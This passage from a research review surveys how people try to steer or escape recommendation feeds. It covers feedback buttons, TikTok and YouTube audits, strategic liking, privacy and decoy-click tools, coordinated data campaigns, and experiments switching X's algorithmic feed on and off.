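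Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) come closer to testing the idea with cookie banners, the notices that ask permission to collect data about people's browsing. They used a browser extension to vary the banners at random while participants browsed. Using a model, they estimated that people would be better off choosing once for the whole browser than answering each site separately, mainly because it would save time.

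That is a reason to want such a setting, but not evidence that it helps people resist manipulation. Someone who meets 20 banners a day and spends five seconds on each would save about ten hours a year by choosing once, even if every answer stayed the same. In the same model, the best banner for consumers had no dark patterns but treated doing nothing as acceptance, presumably because many people don't mind cookies enough to refuse them. People setting their own defaults may therefore choose less privacy than a privacy campaigner would want for them.

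A personal default also works only if the company cooperates. On the mock streaming site, some participants who had chosen privacy saw repeated prompts to reconsider. If websites can keep asking people to override a browser setting, people have to keep refusing, and the setting doesn't save them time or relieve the pressure.

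## Feedback buttons and other feed controls

Feed controls depend on the company's cooperation even more than browser settings do, because the company decides what pressing "Not interested" does. Tests of that button have produced very different results. Automated accounts that kept pressing it on videos about one topic cut that topic's share of YouTube's homepage by more than 80% on average, and one test on TikTok also found a drop of more than 80%. But when Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's button with real people, the button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

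### What one press does to a score

Suppose Dina has won her Seiko, has had enough of watch repair, and presses "Not interested" on a repair clip. A recommender can respond by applying a rule, such as never showing her that clip again, or use the press to predict how she will respond to other clips.

X, formerly Twitter, has published code that shows how such evidence can affect a ranking. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the software estimates how likely a user is to take actions such as liking a post, lingering on it, pressing "Not interested" or blocking its author. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for signs of rejection, and adds up the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that an earlier version of the code gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time pressing the "Not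 interested" button.

The table applies this kind of formula to Dina's feed, with invented numbers. Each clip's score is the chance that she likes it, plus twice the chance that she finishes it, minus ten times the chance that she presses "Not interested".

| Clip | Likes it | Finishes it | Presses "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch repair, before any press | 10% | 60% | 2% | 1.10 |
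| Watch repair, after one press | 10% | 60% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Watch repair, after several presses | 10% | 60% | 8% | 0.50 |
| Baking | 5% | 40% | 1% | 0.75 |

The first press doubles the estimated chance that she will reject the next repair clip. But she usually finishes these clips, so watch repair still ranks above baking, even though the button has a much larger weight than watching in this example. Watch repair drops below baking only after several presses, and it could recover if she watches a few more clips to the end.

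Companies have some reason not to read too much into a single press. Dina might be tired of watches, dislike the narrator, or have seen the clip before. *CoNRec* (2026), which proposes a model for predicting what people dislike, reports that current systems typically filter out the disliked item itself for good, and that the next item a user disliked fell within their main area of dislike only 7% of the time. Presses are also far rarer than signs of interest, so the software has little to learn from.

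People skip videos more often than they press feedback buttons, but skips are harder to interpret. *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) found that the short videos people skipped were in much the same categories as the ones they watched, so a skip doesn't necessarily mean that someone dislikes that kind of video.

Companies promise different things for different buttons. In *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, Meta says only that after someone presses "Not interested", the system "will attempt to filter out similar content". YouTube's *Giving you more control over your Homepage and Up Next videos* (2019) made a firmer promise about "Don't recommend channel", saying that people should no longer see that channel among their suggestions, though they might still find it by searching. The button does not block other channels on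 the same subject. Few people seem to give feedback about whole subjects. Of the 34 users Li and colleagues interviewed, 21 had marked posts as "Not interested", but only three had picked topics from a list of interests.

### A working button and a dummy one

For Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* (2022), 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. For some volunteers, pressing it secretly triggered one of YouTube's own controls. For others it did nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline. The experiment is dated, since YouTube has had years to change its software, but nobody seems to have repeated it on that scale.

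The researchers then paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a recommendation as bad if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a machine learning model estimated the rest. Compared with the dummy button, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

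These reductions are relative to a small starting value of about 23 too-similar pairs per 1,000 in the dummy group. If the percentages hold for all pairs, the channel button would have prevented about ten of those 23, and "Not interested" two or three.

Even "Don't recommend channel" did not completely block the rejected video's channel, despite the promise that it would. About 0.1% of later recommendations still came from that channel, compared with about 0.4% with the dummy button. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had gone back to the channel through a search, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

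### Bots that pressed up to forty times

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, reached almost the opposite ranking with data from August 2022. They ran 140 automated accounts, of which 139 finished. Each account watched 40 videos from channels on one topic (the alt-right, antitheism, or the political left or right in the US), then tried one way of getting rid of the topic 40 times. To test the "Not interested" button, the account looked for a video on the topic on its homepage, pressed the button if it found one, and refreshed the page.

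| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The bots' samples were small. Five bots tested each control on each topic, and the researchers recorded ten homepage recommendations per bot. With "Not interested", antitheist videos fell from 42% of the homepage to 2%, or from 21 videos to one. Still, the button reduced recommendations on all four topics by a statistically significant amount. So did "Don't recommend channel", though by less.

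The number of times the button was pressed may explain much of the disagreement. If each press of "Not interested" removed 11% of what remained of a topic, 18 presses would remove 88% of it, so both figures could be right for the same button. A volunteer who rejected one horror trailer and kept browsing gave YouTube much less information than a bot that did nothing but press the button.

The same arithmetic doesn't work for the channel button, because a control that removed 43% of the topic's recommendations each time would have eliminated them long before the fortieth attempt. The recommendations left on the bots' homepages suggest why. After "Don't recommend channel", no more than 2% of recommendations came from channels the bots had blocked, but other channels on the topic remained or took their place. After "Not interested", none came from the channels the bots had rejected, and few came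 from similar ones. That would make "Not interested" the better choice for avoiding a topic and the channel button the better choice for avoiding a particular channel.

Mozilla's data don't entirely fit this, because the channel button was also the most effective when the researchers looked only at pairs of videos from different channels. Perhaps people who stop seeing a channel click on fewer similar videos, and YouTube adjusts its recommendations in response.

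The findings on watch history are easier to reconcile. The bots had watched 40 videos and made 40 deletions, so they could erase their entire viewing history on the topic. Mozilla's volunteers removed individual videos from what may have been years of viewing.

The bots also watched no videos while they were pressing "Not interested", whereas Mozilla's volunteers could reject one war video and watch another that evening. Liu and colleagues raise this as a weakness of Mozilla's experiment, along with the chance that volunteers used YouTube's own buttons as well as the extension's. Both make it harder to measure what the button can do on its own, but Mozilla's figure is probably the better guide to what it does for people who go on using YouTube as usual.

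In the study that used bots, none of the controls had a significant effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. Mozilla found that all of them worked slightly less well there than on the homepage. Presumably, the current video is such strong evidence of what someone wants at that moment that it outweighs an earlier button press.

Controls also can't help people who don't know they exist. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, about 44% of adult YouTube users in the US did not know about the "Not interested" button. Mozilla's more visible button roughly doubled the feedback people gave, from 23 to 50 responses per 1,000 videos watched, with the heaviest users excluded. The researchers found no sign that people watched fewer videos as a result.

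### Copied accounts on TikTok

The most careful comparison of how buttons and watch time affect a feed is the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, published in May 2026. Two TikTok accounts rarely have the same history, so it is hard to tell why their feeds differ. The researchers solved this by copying accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok as a bot watched or skipped each video, then sent the same data again on behalf of a new account. In a check with cooking videos, four copies received feeds statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

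The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, and each phase lasted 200 videos. In the first phase, a bot searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its main feed and skipped the rest. Cooking and betting each came to fill 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. In the feed of a bot that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of videos and the other two topics 1.5% each.

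The researchers then made copies that behaved differently. In a preliminary test with cooking, two copies kept watching the topic, two skipped it, and two pressed "Not interested".

| What the copies did | Cooking videos, out of 400 | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping videos on the topic reduced how often it appeared by nearly half. Pressing the button reduced it by 84%, to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from a feed without personalization. The second result is more impressive than it looks because accounts assigned to the button watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, which sent TikTok a sign of interest that the rejection outweighed.

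Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each topic, and the button did significantly better than skipping in three runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other runs, skipping worked about as well. Skipping is also easier, since TikTok hides the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

### When the viewer goes back

In the final phase, half of the copies kept rejecting the topic for another 200 videos. The other half started watching it again. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that was still skipping them or pressing the feedback button.

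| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Accounts of the audit often leave out that the bots whose rejected topics returned had gone back to watching videos on those topics. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, from the researchers' own university, opens by warning that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping", and mentions only further down that the bots watched the videos. The paper's abstract likewise describes accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest". A reader could easily conclude that the button's effect wears off by itself, which the audit did not test. Testing this would require another group of copies of the bots that stopped pressing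 the button and then either skipped videos on the topic or watched them no more than other videos.

The results for the "Not interested" button look fairly encouraging. In ten of fifteen runs, an account that had pressed it could then watch every video it saw on the topic without its feed detectably filling up with them again. This may be partly because the button had left few such videos to watch. Of the fifteen accounts that had only skipped videos on the topic, four avoided a relapse. With so few runs, some of the difference could be due to chance.

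A relapse also doesn't prove that TikTok had ignored the earlier rejection. The first phase showed that a new account that watched every cooking video would also get more of them, and the audit had no such account in the final phase for comparison. If the rejected topic came back more slowly than it would have for a new account, the button was still having some effect.

With only five runs per topic, the differences between topics are hard to explain. Sports betting is much rarer on TikTok than cooking, and the company restricts gambling content, so a returning viewer may have found less to watch. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) also found much stronger personalization for cooking and US politics than for vaccines or climate change. A button that removes cooking videos may therefore work differently on vaccine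 rumours.

Real users also forget to press the button, share videos with friends, and may find a new interest that replaces the old one. Kaplan and colleagues accept that people who say the button didn't work may be right, because a statistically significant reduction can still leave more videos on a topic than they expected.

A company could defend the relapses by saying that people change their minds. If Dina rejects repair clips in March and watches six in May, she may want them back, or she may be tired and unable to sleep. The company can't tell which from her viewing time. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), a researcher of news recommenders proposes letting people specify what kind of rejection they mean. They could ask for less of a subject, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice. Reading one related article would not end a pause early,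 while a softer "show less" request could keep adapting to what they watch. Voluntary European Commission guidelines from 2025 already recommend that children's feedback should have lasting effects.

### Sliders and written requests

The newest controls let people name a topic without waiting for a video to reject. TikTok's "Manage Topics" has sliders for more than ten categories, such as dance and sports, and eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025) reported that TikTok had added one for AI-generated content. The categories are broad, so Dina could turn down sports but not watch repair. Trattner notes that TikTok also says the sliders don't remove a subject entirely.

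Users can make written requests as specific as they like. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a list of each user's predicted interests, which users can correct by typing what they want to see more or less of. The feature began with short videos and covered the whole app by June 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported that Facebook followed in October with a chatbot that adds or removes interests.

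Apps differ in how long a request lasts and what other signals they weigh against it. On Threads, users write "Dear Algo" and their request in a public post. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the feed then changes for three days. That suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television programme, but someone trying to avoid diet videos would have to repeat the request publicly every three days. On Facebook, Meta combines written requests with its existing signals, so the user's own watch time may count against a request to see less of something.

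In the US, YouTube is testing a custom feed, separate from the main feed, that people create by describing what they want, such as short guided meditations after work. The description expires after 30 days without use. YouTube says that videos watched in the custom feed are added to the user's regular watch history and may influence the main homepage.

Instagram, Meta and YouTube give no figures in these announcements for how much a request changes what people see, and there seem to be no independent tests either. In November 2026, the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* described doctoral student Cameron Moy's review of the controls on five platforms. Moy wrote that there is "little understanding" of how these tools alter feeds.

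Copied accounts would suit such a test well. One copy could ask for fewer cooking videos and then skip them, and a second could make the same request but keep watching them. Two more could make no request, with one skipping the videos and the other watching them. The second copy matters most because its behaviour contradicts its request, as people's often does. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) supports written requests partly because people habitually engage with addictive material that they would rather see less of. It proposes an editable log of past requests, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one. But an app could store every request and still give it too little weight to affect the feed, so somebody would have to check the feed as well as the log.

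People may not write many requests to a feed even when they can. In *PILOT* (2025), ten people tried prototype controls for a social media feed. When written requests were available, only four people wrote one, and nine still used the buttons on individual posts. The others didn't write requests mostly because the other controls had already given them what they wanted. Six people wanted more variety or balance, or a little unfamiliar material, but none of them could ask for it directly. It is hard to write a request for something new, especially after a year of watching what the feed suggested.

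### What a cleaner feed does for the viewer

These audits measured only exposure. Even Mozilla, which had real volunteers, compared videos without testing whether the volunteers' beliefs or wishes had changed. A fall from 30.5% of a feed to 4.75% might well help someone who is trying to stop gambling, if a person could achieve it, but two or three fewer bad matches in a thousand probably would not. Both are guesses, because no one has measured how pressing the button changes a feed's influence on people. Liu and colleagues also point out that people have to see an unwanted video before they can reject it, so some of its influence may come before they press the button.

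Mozilla's experiment already had the groups needed to test whether feedback buttons affect people's beliefs and behavior. Some volunteers had a working button, some had a dummy, and others had no extra button. Researchers could use the same three groups for the crash-diet experiment imagined in the first section, and compare people's beliefs and diets a few months later. Comparing the working button with the dummy would show the effect of the cleaner feed. Researchers could also compare the dummy with no button to see whether rejecting a video changes people's minds by itself, even when the software ignores it.

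## Behaving strategically and hiding data

When an app learns from everything people do, they can influence it in ways besides pressing buttons. They can skip a clip they would have enjoyed, give a thumbs-up to a song they hate, or browse where the company can't link the visit to them. Many people report doing this. Researchers have mostly measured whether people try these tactics, and much less often whether the tactics improve their feeds or leave them less influenced.

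### Skipping a video you would enjoy

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of user. A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable with the item on the screen. A strategic user will give up some enjoyment now to get better items later. The model comes from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), which criticised developers for assuming that people's reactions depend only on what they see and not on the algorithm that chose it.

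Call the item Z, the user's behaviour B, and the enjoyment that results U(Z, B). The two users then solve different problems:

- **Naive:** choose the behaviour B that makes U(Z, B) as large as possible.
- **Strategic:** choose a rule for behaving that makes the expected total U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) as large as possible, where T is the number of items.

In the strategic problem, each later item depends on the user's earlier behaviour, according to the user's beliefs about how the algorithm works. When only one item is left, the two problems are the same.

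Suppose Dina has time for two clips. The first is a watch repair, which gives her 3 points of enjoyment if she watches it and none if she skips it. The second will be either another repair, worth 2 points, or a comedy sketch, worth 6. The app shows another repair if it predicts she is interested in repairs, and the sketch otherwise. Her total enjoyment depends on how the app makes that prediction.

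| What Dina does with the first clip | App uses watch time | App uses likes only | App uses last month's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and likes it | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Watches without liking it | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Skips it | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

If Dina were naive, she would watch the clip whatever the app did. If she believes the app uses watch time, she skips it, and she gains a point if she is right. But if the app actually uses last month's history, she gets 2 points instead of the 5 she would have gotten by naively watching the clip.

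Her belief might be roughly right on TikTok, where Kaplan and colleagues' accounts got fewer cooking videos after skipping them. But most apps combine several signals and rarely explain how.

The model also assumes that what people enjoy is fixed. A strategy that gets Dina more of what she enjoys doesn't stop the app from changing her tastes.

### One music player, several descriptions

To test whether people behave strategically, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people for two five-minute listening sessions and analysed data from 657 of them. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. They told a third group nothing about how the algorithm worked. In reality, the player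 picked every song at random.

People who were told that likes mattered pressed the like and dislike buttons an average of 11.7 times, compared with 6.4 times for people who were told that listening time mattered. That is about 1.8 times as often, though the researchers report 1.9. Some participants may have taken the description as a request to press the buttons. But that wouldn't explain why people who were told about listening time pressed them an average of 3.0 fewer times than people who were told nothing, since their instructions never mentioned the buttons. They seem to have assumed beforehand that likes count, and to have pressed less once they thought listening time counted more.

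The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They were apparently giving up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm faster.

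One result doesn't fit the model well. Half the participants weren't going to receive recommendations, so they had nothing to gain from adapting to the algorithm, and how it was described should have affected them less than the other half. Cen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, which they call surprising. Participants may have brought habits with them from Spotify, or they may have wanted to help the researchers learn what the public likes.

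In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents described behaving strategically on other platforms, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten sessions, and the 47% is an average across them with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also suggested examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar ones.

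The answers do show a variety of tactics. One person hated a particular Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another tried to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by liking videos they disliked, disliking ones they liked, and leaving things playing in an empty room. Both people liked things they didn't actually like, though the first was trying to help the algorithm and the second to confuse it. Such data is also a problem for an AI assistant that learns from what people choose.

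The songs were random, so no strategy could improve what people heard, and the experiment can't show whether any of these tactics work. To test them, researchers could let the music player respond to people's behaviour, ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to react to each song as if their reactions wouldn't affect later ones, and compare how much the two halves enjoyed the later songs.

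### Who bears the cost

Strategic behaviour is a greater burden for some people than for others. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a platform that uses new users' choices to decide what to recommend. In the main example, a majority and a minority each have their own favourite kind of video, and both also like mainstream videos.

Suppose Owen enjoys 90% of Welsh-language videos, 90% of the football highlights that everyone watches, and none of the English soap-opera clips that most other people prefer. If he watches the football, the platform may take him for a typical viewer and fill his feed with soaps. If he cares twice as much about later recommendations as about the trial period, he does best to skip all the football, even though he would enjoy nearly all of it. Viewers in the majority can watch what they like, because the platform classifies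 them correctly whether they watch soaps or football.

Owen may also have to exaggerate. One of the 100 American TikTok users whom Haupt and colleagues surveyed made a point of interacting with the right types of video "even if I don't really love the content". Minority viewers therefore look more stereotypical than they are.

Skipping the football also harms other Welsh speakers. Once most of them skip it, watching it becomes evidence that a viewer doesn't speak Welsh, so a new Welsh-speaking viewer who watches it because they like it is more likely to be shown soaps. Haupt and colleagues proved that, in a population with two types of user, any member of a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well if the rest of the group stopped.

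The model makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that users know exactly how the algorithm works, whereas the people in the survey relied on guesses. The second is that the platform has the same goals as its users, so the harm arises even without a company trying to keep people watching. As one remedy, Haupt and colleagues propose that the platform promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos. Owen could then watch football freely, though the platform would know less about him and might recommend worse videos later.

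### Private windows, spare accounts and blockers

People can also try to withhold signals rather than send misleading ones. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants used private browsing when they were curious about something but didn't want to be shown more of it. One kept many YouTube accounts so that opening a link from a friend wouldn't affect the main one.

Around 30% of the TikTok users in the other survey said a private mode would change what they watched. Ten people would watch videos they currently avoid, such as embarrassing ones, nine would watch things they like but don't want filling their feed, and nine would explore more. Knowing that the app learns from them already narrows what these people watch. A private mode would let them watch more freely, regardless of how it affected their feed.

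How much a private browsing window hides depends on who collects the data. Many websites load code from companies such as Google. The visitor's browser then sends the company the page's address and a cookie, a piece of text that identifies the browser. The company can use the cookie to link visits to different sites. Degeling and Herrmann (2016), in *Your Interests According to Google*, found that an average user's browser contacted Google this way on about 83% of page visits, even though nobody was logged in.

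A private window doesn't use the browser's existing cookies, but a tracker may still recognise the browser from its combination of settings and features, a technique known as fingerprinting. Blocking software such as uBlock Origin, which millions of people use, stops the browser from sending many tracking requests. *HARPO* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2021) points out that advertisers and trackers can often get round the blocking rules. Some websites turn away visitors who use a blocker, and using one may itself mark a person as someone who cares about privacy.

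None of this hides much from a service that someone is signed in to. If Dina watches repair clips on her video app, the company sees that without needing a cookie from another website. A second account would keep the clips from affecting her main feed, but its own feed would adapt to them just as quickly.

### Hiding among false clicks

Obfuscation tools add false data to a user's real data. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, sends made-up queries to a search engine to hide the user's real ones among them. AdNauseam, another extension, hides adverts from the user and clicks on them in the background.

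Suppose Dina clicks on ten watch adverts in a month, and a tool adds 90 false clicks. If it spreads them evenly over 30 subjects, including watches, then watches have 13 clicks and the other subjects have three each, so her interest still stands out. If the tool instead puts ten clicks on each of nine other subjects, all ten subjects tie. This hides her interest much better, but the tool needs data on which interest to hide.

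Even well-chosen noise fails if the company can remove it. According to Degeling and Herrmann, a company can look for individual visits or searches that seem automatic, or for a whole profile that doesn't resemble any normal person's. TrackMeNot's first version drew its queries from a fixed list of keywords, so, as *TrackMeNot* (2011) explains, any search that used a word outside the list had to be real. The developers dealt with this criticism within a month. But according to *Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2017), researchers defeated later versions with ordinary machine learning and only a short history of someone's searches.

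Degeling and Herrmann tested decoy visits on real Google advertising profiles. They had an automated browser visit about 100 links posted by each of 506 Reddit users and recorded the interests Google assigned. Each user's interests fell into about eight of 24 broad categories. Three months later they repeated the visits, sometimes adding decoys. The table shows how many categories appeared or disappeared on average, compared with the original profile.

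| Decoy visits added | New categories | Lost categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.84 |
| 25 random sites | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 25 sites linked to unlikely interests | 2.29 | 1.65 |
| 50 sites linked to unlikely interests | 2.67 | 1.64 |

The profiles changed considerably even without decoys, perhaps because news pages had aged. Random decoys added little further change. Targeted decoys added more, and 50 of them roughly doubled the number of new categories, but Degeling and Herrmann still judged this "not very effective".

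The last column is more discouraging, because decoys gave people false interests without making Google drop more of the old ones. An advertiser looking for watch enthusiasts could still have found Dina, along with some people who had no interest in watches. The researchers saw no sign that Google was filtering out decoys, although they would have been easy to spot because the browser spent exactly a minute on every page.

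Zhang and colleagues built a more sophisticated tool, HARPO, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to choose decoy pages that suit each person's browsing. They tested its effect on interest profiles from the data broker Oracle and on advertisers' bids to show someone an advert. More than 40% of the interests in the resulting profiles were wrong, and for the same number of decoys HARPO did up to 16 times as well as existing tools. Advertisers' bids also rose sixfold. The researchers count this as a success because the bids no longer matched the person's interests, but the higher bids also mean that advertisers still wanted to reach that person.

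HARPO also assumes that the tracker hasn't identified the person and has no earlier, accurate profile of them. A video app that someone has used for two years has both their identity and such a profile.

AdNauseam's makers wanted to protect the people who install it, but also to make advertising companies' data less valuable for everybody and to protest openly. Advertisers usually pay for clicks, so false clicks could also make them distrust the companies that sell the space. In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, Howe and Nissenbaum accept that uBlock, the best blocker of the time, exposed its users to less risk, because AdNauseam has to contact advertising companies in order to click. But they found AdNauseam safer than the more popular AdBlock Plus. Google banned AdNauseam from its Chrome store.

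Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling* cites tests, reported by MIT Technology Review, in which Google failed to filter out most of the false clicks. The tests show that the clicks registered, but not that they gave Google an inaccurate profile of anyone. Zhang and colleagues think random clicking has limited effect.

All these tests examined only the company's data about a person. None measured whether people with a muddled profile saw less persuasive adverts or bought less. A muddled profile could make adverts less relevant but no less effective if a good discount or a countdown clock sells the product.

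### Changing a model together

One person's data makes almost no difference to a model trained on millions of people, but a coordinated group can have a large effect. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on 25,000 freelancers' résumés to predict skills such as web development. A simulated group inserted an unusual dash every 20 words and relabelled their résumés with one chosen skill. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the data, was enough to make the model predict that skill for résumés containing the dash.

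Such a small group can succeed because the dash is rare in ordinary résumés, so the model learns what it means almost entirely from the group's. Hardt and colleagues showed that, for a perfectly trained model, the group's success rate is at least 1 − r(1 − α)/α, where α is the group's share of the data and r is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 has the dash, a group that makes up 1% of the data will succeed at least 90% of the time. If one in 100 has it, the guarantee falls to 1%, though the group might do better in practice.

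The group had more power in this experiment than most users would. Freelancers can edit their résumés, but they may not control the labels a company attaches to them. When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen skill, which was 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the skill in its list but did not reliably put it first.

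Groups also have to persuade people to join. Suppose taking part takes $2 worth of effort, and outsiders get 80% of whatever benefit members get. Joining is then worthwhile only if members get more than $10 in benefit, which a small group may be unable to deliver. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a group that gets past this point can sustain itself, but somebody may have to subsidise it until then.

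In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans who tried to promote a new song by each adding it to a playlist. They used a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on about a million Spotify playlists. Putting the song at the same early position in every playlist did not get it recommended more. Putting it directly after the least popular song in each playlist worked far better, because the training data contained few other examples of what follows that song.

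With about 250 playlists, or 0.025% of the data, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the playlists. It got about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song in the same number of playlists. The model recommended it for at most about 0.6% of playlists, but that might still matter a lot to an unknown musician. Fans would need to know which songs are unpopular, but public streaming counts were a good enough guide for larger groups.

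Fans already try this. When Taylor Swift released a new version of an album, fans swapped tips on making the old one disappear, according to a news story cited in *Sync or Sink* (2025). That paper derives limits on what groups can achieve when there is noise and more than one group is acting. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) also covers several groups acting on one model, and finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) continues this work.

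Privacy technology could make it harder for people to steer a model with their data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers groups facing a model trained with differential privacy, a method that protects individuals by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result. That limit presumably also weakens the data the group is using to steer the model.

People can change a model without protecting themselves from it. The fans in the playlist study kept getting recommendations about as relevant as before, which Baumann and Mendler-Dünner count as an advantage because it makes people more willing to join. The biggest change was in recommendations of the new song, which went mostly to strangers, who didn't know about the campaign. To them, the fans were another source of hidden influence. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that an already popular artist, or one person with thousands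 of playlists, could use the same method.

Another of Hardt and colleagues' strategies, which comes closer to protecting a group's members, is to try to make a model ignore a piece of information, such as a sensitive personal detail. Hardt and colleagues analysed this strategy mathematically, but their experiments tested only the planting of a signal. For example, a group of tired viewers might want a video app to stop using the time of night to decide what they will watch. They would have to respond to videos at midnight as people typically do over the whole day, and viewers who could do that would have little need to change the app.

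## Turning personalization off or limiting use

Instead of trying to manipulate an app's recommendations, people can turn off personalization, use the app less, or leave. Researchers have tested all three options on real users, and in several cases they measured users' opinions as well as what appeared in their feeds. On X, turning the algorithm on shifted people's political views within seven weeks, but turning it off did not shift them back.

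### Two experiments on X

In 2023, X had two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. "For you" reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used the tabs to run two experiments at once, without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active US users, of whom 76% already used "For you" and 24% used "Following". They paid each person $2.50 to use one randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks, so some people had to switch and others kept the one they had. The main results cover 4,965 people.

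Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these views.

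| Final figures (%) | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed with algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky views | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm and people who had switched away from it held these views about as often as its established users. But the study randomized only whether people switched, not which feed they started on. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for hard news.

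On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved opinion 0.02 in the same direction. The reported figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for that effect, which rules out a full reversal of the shift from turning it on. A shortage of participants can't explain why turning it off did so little, since three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

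Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The shift in opinion seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### What stays after switching off

Gauthier and colleagues attribute their result to the algorithm changing whom people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

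People who had switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

A chronological feed can preserve the algorithm's earlier influence. If Dina followed eight watch repairers because her app kept recommending them, a chronological feed of the accounts she follows would still show her their posts.

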